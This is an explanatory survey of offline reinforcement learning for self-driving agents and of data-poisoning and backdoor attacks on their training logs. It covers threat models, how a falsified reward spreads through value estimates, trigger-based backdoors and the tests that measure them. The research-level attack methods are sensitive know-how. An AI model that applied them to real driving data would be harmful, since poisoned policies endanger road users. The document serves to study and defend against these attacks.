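# Adversarial robustness evaluation of driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning

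## How does an agent learn to drive from a fixed set of recordings?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of recorded experience, and the program never acts in its environment while it learns. For a self-driving car, the recordings are a log of past trips that contains what the sensors registered, what the driver did, and a score for the result. Training produces a policy, which is a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to an action such as steering and throttle. Because the agent learns only from the log, anyone who can change the log can affect how the agent drives. Adversarial robustness evaluation measures how such an agent drives when someone is trying to make it fail.

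Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driving agent that accelerates towards a red light, receives a negative reward and changes its policy accordingly. That mistake is harmless in a simulator but could kill someone on a public road. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names autonomous driving among the fields where learning by interaction is dangerous. Logs of ordinary driving can be collected without extra risk.

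### The learning problem

When a car is closing on a slow lorry on a motorway, the state $s_t$ at time step $t$ describes the car's speed and heading, the gap to the lorry, and the vehicles in the next lane. The action $a_t$ is a steering angle and a throttle setting. The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores the step, for example one point for every metre of progress and minus ten for a crash. In the dataset, a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one trip. The word can also mean a vehicle's path on the road over time, so the intended meaning will be stated. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode of driving. With these rewards, a car that gains two metres in each of three steps and then hits the lorry has a return of minus four.

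Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the crash in the fourth step costs only 7.29 points, and the same episode is worth −1.87. In practice $\gamma$ usually sits much closer to 1, because a collision may lie many steps ahead. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return:

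$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) write the driving task in this form in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. The expectation is over the trips that $\pi$ itself would drive, so an online learner can estimate it by letting $\pi$ drive. An offline learner has only a static dataset $D$ of recorded steps $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Researchers call the person or program that drove the recorded trips the behaviour policy. The difficulty of offline learning comes from the mismatch between this policy and $\pi$.

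### What the log leaves out

Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. They use regression to fit the estimate for each recorded step to the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$. Although the state $s'$ comes from the log, the action $a'$ comes from the new policy, and the log may contain nothing like it. For example, the new policy might overtake on the hard shoulder when the log holds ten thousand ordinary overtakes and none on the hard shoulder.

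A neural network still estimates the value of driving onto the hard shoulder, even if the recordings never show it. If that estimate is too high, training moves the policy towards the shoulder, because it favours the action with the highest estimate. The error also inflates the estimates for earlier states. An online learner would try the manoeuvre, lose points and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it, so the error remains.

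Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and measured its effects on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, they trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of the agents collected that data by acting. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, they trained an agent on a million steps from an expert. The agent soon began choosing actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. More data does not reliably solve the problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the return of a simulated running robot rises and then collapses as training continues, and larger datasets generally did not prevent the collapse.

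The recordings lack some states as well as some actions. Suppose a learner copies a perfect recorded driver and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on situations like the recorded ones. A small drift towards the kerb can put the car where no recorded driver ever was. Further errors are likelier there, and the car may never return to familiar situations. For a trip of $H$ steps, Levine and colleagues give $H^2\epsilon$ as the best possible bound on the expected number of errors, leaving aside a constant. The bound falls to $H\epsilon$ if the learner can drive and receive the correct action for each state it reaches, provided it has the same error rate on those states. For 1,000 steps and one error in a thousand, the bounds are 1,000 and 1, so the first guarantees nothing because it allows an error at every step.

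### How the algorithms respond

Behaviour cloning, the copying just described, trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. It therefore has no value estimate to inflate, but it also cannot distinguish a good overtake in the log from a reckless one.

Policy-constraint methods use the rewards and restrict the choice of action. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, first trains a generative model to propose actions that a recorded driver might have taken in the current state. It draws $n$ proposals, adjusts each by at most a small amount $\Phi$, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ is equivalent to cloning when it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning, including the overestimation, when both are unlimited. Of the methods they tested, only BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting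 policy on every task, although plain cloning did best where the data came from an expert. They also prove that a simplified version does at least as well as the data-collecting policy, but only where each action has one fixed outcome, which is not the case in traffic.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the choice of action free and penalises the value estimate instead. At each round it solves

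$$\min_{Q}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is the regression from before, where $y$ is the target $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, computed from the previous round's estimate. The new term, in brackets, lowers the estimated value of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that favours actions with high current estimates, and raises the estimated value of actions in the log. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of this adjustment. Using the hard shoulder loses value whenever it is drawn from $\mu$, and no recorded example raises it again. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when $\mu$ matches the policy and $\alpha$ is large enough, the average estimate under that policy does not exceed its true value, with high probability, although the estimate for a single action can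 still be too high.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action in the first place. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, add a second function $V(s)$, the value of a state, and fit the two by minimising

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

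The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.9$, a recorded action whose value is above $V(s)$ gets nine times the weight of one that is below it by the same amount, so $V(s)$ moves towards the value of the better recorded actions. Using a separate $V$ also helps avoid rewarding luck. A driver who forces a way into a small gap may get through because the car behind happened to brake, and $L_Q$ averages over such outcomes, whereas a cruder version would reward the gamble. A final step trains the agent to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose value is above $V(s)$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes IQL as proof that an offline learner can improve without maximising over actions that the data do not support.

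*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) estimates the ratio $w(s,a)=d(s,a)/d^{D}(s,a)$, where $d$ is how often the best policy would be in a given state and take a given action, and $d^{D}$ is how often that pair appears in the log. A ratio of 3 for braking behind a lorry would mean braking there three times as often as in the recordings. Methods that estimate this ratio are called distribution correction methods. A penalty discourages the two sets of frequencies from drifting far apart. COptiDICE also maximises reward while keeping an expected cost, such as one for leaving the lane, under a limit. Cost estimates from finite data can be too low, and in the paper's tests, policies trained on the plain estimate sometimes far exceeded the limit. COptiDICE therefore applies the limit to a pessimistic upper estimate of the cost.

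Sequence models do not use a value estimate. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the network design behind large language models to predict the next action from recent states, actions and returns-to-go. A return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come in a recording. At deployment, the operator enters a desired return and subtracts each reward as it arrives, and the model outputs the actions that went with such returns in the data. In a toy example, a model trained only on random walks through a graph generated shortest paths when asked for the highest return. On simulated walking and running robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. On the Atari game Qbert, it scored 15.4, compared with 104.2 for CQL.

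Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CDT), adapted the idea to tasks with a safety limit. CDT takes a cost-to-go as a second input, and the operator sets a safety budget as well as a desired return. *CORMA* (2026), a recent successor, specifies that after each step the reward is subtracted from the desired return and the cost from the safety budget. The same trained network can thus drive more or less cautiously, depending on the two values the operator sets before the trip.

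### Simulators and datasets

CARLA-Lane, a lane-following task in the CARLA simulator, is the oldest of the common driving tests. It belongs to D4RL, a collection of offline datasets from 2020 that became the field's standard benchmark. The CARLA-Lane dataset holds 100,000 samples. The agent receives images of 48 by 48 pixels, which is probably enough detail to find the edge of a lane but not much else. CARLA-Lane is the only driving task among the four that Gong and colleagues use.

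MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, gives the agent a list of 259 numbers instead of an image. They describe the ego vehicle (the one the agent drives), its route and its surroundings, and some are distances like those a laser scanner would measure. The agent outputs steering and throttle. It earns reward for progress along the road and for arriving, and loses reward for crashing or leaving the road. Chen and colleagues call their MetaDrive agents end-to-end, which normally means going from raw sensor data to control commands, but they add that the simulator provides processed features, so the policy never has to find a car in an image or a cloud of laser points.

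DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline reinforcement learning, includes MetaDrive recordings. Each recorded step has a cost as well as a reward, as COptiDICE and CDT require. Before testing any attacks, Chen and colleagues trained three algorithms on unaltered data and ran each for 100 episodes per task. The table gives the mean return and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the car failed to reach its destination safely.

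| Algorithm | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 210.52 (21%) | 180.30 (42%) | 207.56 (25%) |
| BCQ | 391.32 (0%) | 256.79 (22%) | 241.74 (0%) |
| COptiDICE | 388.06 (0%) | 319.06 (23%) | 267.39 (18%) |

Cloning trails on every task, as the theory would lead one to expect. But the other two are not good drivers either, once the maps include crossroads and roundabouts: a car that fails on about one trip in five is a long way from a product. (The medium and hard returns for COptiDICE change places elsewhere in the same paper, so the order of those two tasks is uncertain.)

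*AD4RL* (Lee, Eom and Kwon, 2024) provides 19 datasets of about a million recorded steps each, covering a highway, a road that loses a lane, and a stretch where the ego vehicle must overtake slower cars. One dataset comes from the Federal Highway Administration's recordings of human drivers on US Highway 101. The other 18 come from simulated drivers of varying skill: a fully trained agent, a half-trained one, a random one, mixtures of these, and a rule-based controller that imitates human habits. The agent receives its own speed, the relative speeds and distances of nearby vehicles, and the density of traffic in each lane. It chooses an acceleration and whether to change lane. The reward combines five terms, for staying near a desired speed, gaining room by changing lane, keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, not cutting in too close, and avoiding accidents.

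No algorithm scores best on all of these datasets. On the human recordings, BCQ scored about 1,502, CQL and IQL about 1,261 each, and cloning 1,202, though scores varied enough between runs that the ranges for BCQ and cloning overlapped slightly. On highway data from the fully trained agent, cloning was level with the best. On data from the random driver, CQL fell to −10, while PLAS, which like BCQ keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, scored 1,543. An algorithm's score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about its score on another, even when neither dataset has been tampered with.

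The human recordings were used only for training. All the AD4RL scores come from a simulator because, according to Lee and colleagues, existing methods for evaluating a new policy from logs alone are not reliable enough.

### How far the method has reached real driving

Offline reinforcement learning for cars is an active line of research, but published studies do not establish that any manufacturer has put such a policy on the road. Two other approaches have a longer record, namely imitation learning (behaviour cloning and its refinements) and reinforcement learning in a simulator followed by transfer to a real vehicle. In 2020, Levine and colleagues took the popularity of simulators as a sign that training on logs did not yet work well enough, since fewer people would build elaborate simulators if it did. In 2024, the AD4RL paper still described driving research as heavily reliant on online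 learning, with offline work at an early stage.

Studies from 2025 make a better case for offline reinforcement learning. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) compares CQL with imitation on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of real traffic recordings released by the robotaxi company Waymo. It reports that CQL produced a markedly more robust and successful driving policy than the best imitation baseline. This result doesn't show how Waymo trains its own cars. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) also builds on CQL and examines which recorded moments should get extra weight in training, since dangerous ones are rare.

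Some offline methods still use imitation. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (2025) keeps the policy close to paths derived from expert driving. It trains on images from several cameras together with the car's speed and steering angle, a much harder input than MetaDrive's list of numbers. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) proposes another kind of constraint for driving. It cites competing planners trained by imitation, such as VAD and DiffusionDrive, and others trained in simulators, such as Think2Drive and CaRL.

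## Why does training on recorded data open a route for poisoning?

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained agent behaves as the attacker wants. An offline learner is vulnerable because it cannot check its recorded data by driving. The danger to cars depends first on who has access to that data.

### From the car to the training run

In *LeRobot goes to driving school*, Yaak describes how it built the open dataset L2D (Learning to Drive). Over three years, 60 electric driving-school cars in 30 German cities made the recordings, with instructors driving some of the trips and learners the others. Each car stored images from six cameras and read its speed, pedals and steering angle from the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic units. At this stage, the driver or anyone with access to the recording equipment or the fleet's storage could alter the data. The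 driver doesn't need to touch a file, since driving strangely on purpose puts strange actions into the log.

Yaak then synchronised the sensors, filled some gaps by interpolation and cut the rate to ten samples a second. Software generated the driving instructions for each trip using the car's position, a large language model and OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. Anyone who controls these programs could change any data that passes through them. Someone who only edits the map could distort the instructions and the planned route, but not the pedal readings.

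The holder of the account that publishes a dataset has the same power. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the history of Yaak's *L2D* showed one contributor account and six changes. Someone who stole that account's password could replace the files, although the history would record the change. A copy on another site might have no history. Yaak also invites outsiders to search its full archive and propose episodes for later releases, subject to review. These episodes come from the fleet's own recordings, so outsiders can influence which trips appear but cannot upload their own.

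The developer carries out the last step. The signals that Yaak lists for L2D do not include a reward, so anyone using them for offline reinforcement learning has to calculate one, for example with a formula like the five-term reward in AD4RL. An employee or a tampered software library could change states, actions and rewards together at this stage. Calculating the rewards afresh would also overwrite any false rewards in the download, so an outside attacker would be limited to changing the states and actions.

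Some recent datasets rely on many more contributors, but those that strangers can most easily contribute to mostly lack recorded actions. In August 2025, ROVR released an open dataset recorded on its hardware by a worldwide network of contributors. ROVR describes it as camera and laser scanner data for estimating depth and recognising objects, and mentions no steering or pedal data. Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026), in *A global dataset of continuous urban dashcam driving*, cut 20,275 hours of footage from 42,032 public YouTube videos. Anybody can upload a video to YouTube, though the team selected the segments by hand, and a developer would have to infer the driver's actions from the footage before training a policy on it. *DriveDNA*, with drives up to July 2026, is closer to what an attacker on a driving policy would need, since it combines forward video with CAN signals from 460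 drivers. Other collections are published by a single company, such as the 1,727 hours that NVIDIA advertises in *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026).

### The outside annotator

A threat model states what an attacker can see and change. In Chen and colleagues' model, the attacker works for an outside annotation service, has access to the entire dataset, and changes actions and rewards without knowing which algorithm the developer will run. To support this assumption, they point out that the labelling company Scale AI annotated the public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet, and that BDD100K used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

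These examples show that outsiders handle driving data, but not that they can edit the columns an attacker would need to change. Annotators of such datasets mostly draw boxes around cars and pedestrians or mark lanes. The car records steering and throttle, as in L2D, so nobody needs to label them by hand. A dishonest annotator could still poison the data indirectly. If the developer builds the state from labelled objects, moving the box around a lorry changes the recorded gap to the lorry and any reward that depends on that gap. It is much harder to see how moving a box could change a recorded lane-keeping action into a sharp left turn.

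The experiment also required more than relabelling. Chen and colleagues sent attacker vehicles through the MetaDrive simulator, recorded what the ego vehicle observed, replaced its actions and rewards, and added the resulting trajectories to the training set. In practice, someone who can do this either supplies data or works for the developer. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) assumes a malicious data provider or processor, which much better matches the capabilities these attacks need.

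Neither *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) nor *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a driving dataset that someone has tampered with when arguing for its threat model. The first gives three examples to show that corrupted data is a practical threat: fake reviews that mislead recommendation systems, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks, and stickers on traffic signs. The stickers deceive a finished system and don't affect its training data. *COPA* mentions a survey in which companies worried more about data poisoning than about other attacks on machine learning, but their concern doesn't show that such attacks have happened. For driving logs, the threat rests on what someone with access could do, and there is little evidence about how often anyone has done it.

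### What an attacker can change, and why

An attacker can alter the state, action or reward in each recorded step. *CS-GBA* (2026) lets the attacker change all three in at most 5% of the steps, and this share of altered data is called the poisoning rate. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, attack datasets of demonstrations, which contain no rewards. Wu and colleagues count changes to whole trajectories, which the attacker may add, remove or replace. Adding or removing a trajectory counts as 1, and replacing one counts as 2 because it removes a real trajectory and adds a false one.

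Which part of the data an attacker would alter depends partly on the algorithm. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so false rewards have no effect on it, but false actions affect it directly. A Decision Transformer takes the sum of future rewards as an input, so raising one reward by 40 points adds 40 to that sum at every earlier step of the same recording.

Attackers also have different goals. Some want an agent that drives badly everywhere. A developer would probably notice this in ordinary testing and refuse to release the agent, so the harm is mostly wasted work, unless the drop in performance is small enough to be blamed on a weak algorithm. Others want a backdoor, a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a fixed mark in the input, as in BAFFLE, or a manoeuvre by other cars, as in the work of Chen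 and colleagues. In CS-GBA, the trigger causes an action that has a low value but resembles actions already in the data. This resemblance matters because many offline algorithms reject unfamiliar actions.

### How one false reward spreads

In the earlier example of the car and the slow lorry, let the discount factor be 0.9. Far behind the lorry, the car can hold its speed, which earns 3 points and ends the episode, or accelerate, which earns nothing and starts closing the gap. While closing in, it can drop back, which earns 2 points and ends the episode, or keep going, which earns nothing and brings it right behind the lorry. There, the episode ends whether the car brakes, which earns 1 point, or pulls out into a gap that is too small, which loses 10.

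An attacker can distort the average reward for a rare action by changing very few records. Suppose a log contains 100 recordings of a car braking right behind a lorry and two of it pulling out. If an attacker changes the reward in one of those two from −10 to +30, the average for pulling out rises from −10 to +10. Adding the same 40 points to one of the braking records would raise the average for braking by only 0.4.

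Training now applies the value update, in its simplest form, to every recorded step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

| Situation | Action | Value from the clean log | Value from the altered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Hold speed | 3 | 3 |
| Far behind | Accelerate | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Closing in | Drop back | 2 | 2 |
| Closing in | Keep going | 0.9 | 9 |
| Right behind | Brake | 1 | 1 |
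| Right behind | Pull out | −10 | 10 |

The false 10 raises the estimate for "keep going" to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which in turn raises the estimate for "accelerate" to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The attacker altered no record of the first two situations, yet the action with the highest estimate has changed in both. A clean agent, meaning one trained by the same algorithm on the unaltered log, holds its speed and earns 3 points. The poisoned agent accelerates, keeps going and pulls out. It estimates a discounted return of 8.1 for this plan, but the actual return is −8.1.

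The safeguards of offline algorithms can weaken this error but do not remove it, because they guard against actions missing from the log, and the log includes pulling out. IQL takes every recorded action into account, so with $\tau=0.9$ the hundred braking records lower the value of being right behind the lorry to about 2.4, compared with 10 in the simple update. The estimate for "keep going" is then about 2.1, barely above the 2 points for dropping back. The agent may still pull out once it is right behind the lorry, but the estimated gain from going there is much smaller.

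### What a few test drives would reveal

An online learner that began with the same altered log would eventually pull out, crash and record −10. After two crashes, the four records would average 0, which is below the 1 point for braking. In a simulator, these crashes do no harm. An offline learner can't correct the error this way, because further training on the same log only repeats the false record.

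Chen and colleagues say that poisoning has equivalent effects offline and online, since both kinds of agent train on poisoned data. That holds if the attacker can keep falsifying rewards as fast as the learner collects them. If the attacker can falsify only a fixed number of rewards, the effect on an online learner shrinks with each unaltered trial it adds to its data.

Zhang and colleagues prove how large the unavoidable loss can be for an offline learner, in a simplified class of problems called linear Markov decision processes. In these, a known list of $d$ features describes each pair of state and action, and both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in the features. The attacker inspects the log and replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the steps with anything at all. For episodes of $H$ steps, no algorithm can promise, with a probability above one in four,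 to come closer to the best policy than a gap of order

$$d\,H\,\epsilon$$

on every such problem. This remains true if the attacker changes only rewards, and a larger log doesn't help.

The reason is the same one that made pulling out easy to falsify. Suppose there are 100 pairs of state and action, each with its own feature. The rarest pair accounts for at most 1% of the log. An attacker who can alter 0.1% of the log can make all the changes to that pair's records, so that at least a tenth of them are false. The guarantee becomes empty once the number of features, $d$, reaches $1/\epsilon$, so 100 features are enough when 1% of the data is altered. With MetaDrive's 259 input numbers, altering about 0.4% would be enough if driving were linear in them. Nobody has shown that it is, and the theorem describes the worst problem in the class, which may not resemble driving.

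For online learning, the best lower bound known to Zhang and colleagues was of order $H\epsilon$, without the factor $d$. They left open whether any online algorithm can achieve it, so this comparison alone does not prove that online learning is safer. A second theorem gives a sharper contrast, which a log of 1,000 choices between two actions can illustrate. In the log, the first action appears 50 times and earns 1 point each time, while the second earns 0.5 on average. The log would look the same whether it was unaltered or the first action never earned anything and an attacker had changed 50 zeros to ones. An algorithm that does well on unaltered data has to choose the first action, so if the log was poisoned, it loses half a point every time.

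An online learner could try each action 500 times. The same attacker, limited to 50 changes, could then raise the average of the worthless action only to 0.1, and the learner would reject it. An offline learner cannot have good guarantees for both clean and corrupted data unless it knows how much corruption to expect or the log covers all the features well. Driving logs seldom have such coverage, as the hard-shoulder example showed. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) extends the robust algorithms beyond linear problems, but it too assumes that the learner knows the total amount of corruption, a figure that someone who downloads a driving dataset does not have.

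### Attacks that lower performance in general

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack that exploits rare behaviour and tested it on a driving task. They first group similar state-action pairs into clusters and describe each short driving sequence by the clusters it passes through, leaving out repeats. This shrinks long stretches of straight driving to almost nothing, so turns stand out. They then find the rarest patterns and shift those recordings slightly until they fall into the same clusters as common ones. The log stays the same size but loses examples of unusual situations.

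In CARLA-Lane, with 1% of the data altered, the average return fell from 191 to 61 for CQL, from 466 to 153 for BCQ and from 384 to 128 for behaviour cloning. When the attackers based the clusters on the internal features of an agent they had trained themselves, the three returns dropped to 30, 72 and 70. The attack also worked without access to the whole log. On a simulated walking robot, it reduced CQL's return from 3,132 to 438 when the attackers had full access, and to 952 when they could reach only 1% of the data.

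Zhou and colleagues explain the damage through coverage. Let $C\geq 1$ bound how much more often the new policy takes an action than the log does. Over $l$ steps the corresponding bound can grow to $C^l$, so a factor of 2 becomes 32 over five steps, and the upper bound on the value error rises with it. But a higher bound does not mean a larger error, and cloning, which has no value estimate, lost about as much as the other methods. The loss is also surprisingly large for such small changes, although each change was limited to 5% of the largest number in the state, so a number close to zero could change by more than its own size. The experiments used one random seed per simulator, and scores in AD4RL varied a good deal between runs even on untouched data, so the driving result needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

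Two later attacks have been tested only on simulated robots. In *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that driving logs usually contain states and actions but no rewards. Their attacker uses a small set of expert recordings to train a scoring function that tells expert actions from worse ones, and uses the scores in place of the missing rewards. The attacker then estimates each step's Shapley value, a game theory measure of the average amount the step adds to the total across all the combinations of other steps it could join. A generative model produces harmful replacements for the actions with the highest values.

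Replacing actions chosen using Shapley values cut CQL's score on a hopping robot from 106.8 to 23.4. Replacing randomly chosen actions cut it to 31.5, so the Shapley values added fairly little to the damage. They mattered more for IQL on a walking robot, where the score was 62.4 after random replacement and 25.7 with the Shapley method. He and colleagues do not say what share of the data they altered, which makes it hard to compare their attack with others or to judge whether a developer would notice it.

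Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to distribute a limited amount of change over the log. They use the temporal-difference error, the gap between the current value estimate for a step and its target:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

A step with a large error $\delta$ strongly affects the network during training. The attacker chooses the size $\epsilon_i$ of the change to each step $i$ to maximise $\sum_i|\delta_i|\epsilon_i$ while keeping $\sum_i\epsilon_i^2$ within a budget. The solution makes each change proportional to $|\delta_i|$. For two steps with errors of 3 and 1 and a budget of 10, changes of 3 and 1 give a total of 10, whereas equal changes give 8.9. This rule is optimal for the formula, but the formula is an approximation because its derivation drops two other factors that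 determine how much a training step affects the network.

In the strongest setting, the attack by Qiu and colleagues cut CQL's return on a walking robot from 3,718 to 681. Random noise lowered it only to 3,152, and an earlier method that gives every chosen step the same limit lowered it to 929. Qiu and colleagues write that their rule beats the earlier method in every configuration, but in one of their CQL runs the earlier method lowered the return to 859 and theirs only to 924. They name three robots but report results only for the walker. They also write in the abstract that the changes evade detection, but the paper contains no detection experiment.

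IQL resisted this attack better than the others, losing 33% of its return while CQL, BCQ and a related method lost over 80%. That fits the lorry example, in which IQL passed on less of a false value. But IQL did no better than CQL when He and colleagues replaced actions, and its score on the hopping robot fell from 97.4 to 24.2. False actions probably do their damage in IQL's final stage, which copies recorded actions.

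### Limits on reward poisoning

False rewards sometimes have surprisingly little effect on the trained agent. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on simulated robot data with every reward set to zero, drawn at random, or reversed in sign. On many datasets the agents still performed well, often better than plain behavior cloning and in some cases better than agents trained on the true rewards. The effect appeared with several algorithms, including CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer.

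Li and colleagues begin their explanation with the pessimism of offline algorithms, which penalise actions that lead away from the recorded data. In effect, the agent maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying where the log has examples for the rest of the episode. If the log contains mostly good behaviour, much of the agent's good behaviour comes from that restriction. The way the data is recorded can also help. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, they ended recordings when the agent touched lava, so the longest recordings were those that reached the key. An agent that tried to stay within the data then went to the key under all three false rewards. Driving logs that stop at a crash could have a similar bias.

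The protection is weaker when the log covers many kinds of driving, including bad driving, because the agent then has more room to follow a false reward. L2D, for example, includes learners' mistakes on purpose. Li and colleagues also did not test an attacker who picks out one dangerous action and raises its reward. If an agent's good behaviour comes largely from the range of recorded examples, as their explanation implies, an attacker should gain more by changing that range than by changing the rewards. This may explain why the attack by Zhou and colleagues works as well as it does.

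The geometry of a problem can also make its rewards hard to poison. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for linear problems. It studies online learning, where the attacker changes rewards as the learner receives them, so the result does not carry over directly to a fixed log. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. The test searches for a false reward function that is linear in the same features and limited in size. In every state the target policy visits, this function must leave the target action's reward unchanged and make that action better than every alternative by some margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, an attack within the tampering limit exists. Otherwise, at least one standard learning algorithm, with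 no special defence, withstands every attack within that limit.

Some attacks are impossible, as a problem with one feature shows. If the reward depends linearly on braking force alone, the best action is always at one end of the scale. No false reward of this kind can make moderate braking strictly better than both gentle and hard braking, however large the attacker's budget.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, after training a network to represent each task in linear form. The attack succeeded in 97 to 100% of cases where the condition predicted success, and failed in 88 to 93% of cases where it predicted failure. The prediction applies to the learned representation and is not guaranteed to hold for the original task. Retraining the network could produce a different representation, which sometimes changed the same task from vulnerable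 to robust.

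## How is a driving agent's robustness tested and scored?

A backdoor test has to compare several crash rates, because a single rate isn't enough to tell why an agent crashes. Suppose an agent trained on a poisoned log crashes when two cars overtake it at the same moment, one on each side. The poisoning may have taught it to crash in that situation, or the agent may crash just as often in ordinary traffic, or the manoeuvre may be too hard for any agent trained offline.

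### The full comparison

| Agent | Traffic | Explanation that a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | The algorithm or the data is too weak to produce a competent driver |
| Clean | With the trigger | The trigger would upset any agent, poisoned or not |
| Poisoned | Ordinary | The poisoning damaged the agent's driving in general |
| Poisoned | Resembling the trigger | The agent reacts to any similar traffic, whether or not the trigger is there |

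The fifth test exposes the poisoned agent to the trigger itself. If the agent drives normally, the poisoning failed to implant the backdoor. If it fails, the other four results show how much of the failure the backdoor caused. A fair estimate is the poisoned agent's drop in performance under the trigger minus the clean agent's drop under the same trigger.

Gong and colleagues tested both poisoned and clean agents with the trigger, so the clean agents' loss can be subtracted from the poisoned agents' loss. When they showed the trigger at one time step in every 20, poisoned agents lost 27.4% of their score on average over four tasks and clean agents lost 3.3%, so about 24 percentage points come from the poisoning. In the driving task, clean agents lost only 1.3%, as one would expect from a white patch that covers less than 1% of the image.

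How a clean agent responds to the trigger matters more when the trigger is a manoeuvre, because two cars cutting past can force even a good driver to brake. Chen and colleagues report results for clean agents in ordinary traffic and for poisoned agents with and without the trigger, but not for clean agents facing the trigger. Poisoned agents that had also trained on harmless lookalikes mostly got through traffic resembling the trigger, so the manoeuvres are probably not very hard to handle, although a single car passing is easier to deal with than two at once. Another hundred episodes with a clean agent facing the trigger would have measured that difficulty directly.

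### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the mean return over $N$ test episodes. Evaluators usually leave out the discount factor here, so that a late crash costs as much as an early one:

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}r_t^{(i)}$$

An agent's return depends on how many points the designers assigned to each event. In the MetaDrive setup of Chen and colleagues, the agent's reward is its forward progress, minus 5 points for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road. With distances in metres, a car that covers 300 metres and then hits another car scores 295 points. A low return in MetaDrive therefore mostly means that the car did not get far.

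Returns from different tasks also have different scales. Gong and colleagues therefore normalise them, using the best clean agent as the maximum and an agent trained to minimise its return as the minimum:

$$R'=\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad \text{loss}=\frac{R'_{\text{normal}}-R'_{\text{trigger}}}{R'_{\text{normal}}}$$

In CARLA-Lane, the best clean agent scores 440 and the deliberately bad one scores −143, a range of 583 points. A poisoned CQL agent scores 419 in ordinary driving and 216 when the trigger appears for 20 consecutive steps. Normalised to that range, its scores are (419 + 143)/583 = 0.964 and (216 + 143)/583 = 0.616, a relative loss of 36.1%. Calculated from the raw returns, the loss is 203/419, or 48.4%.

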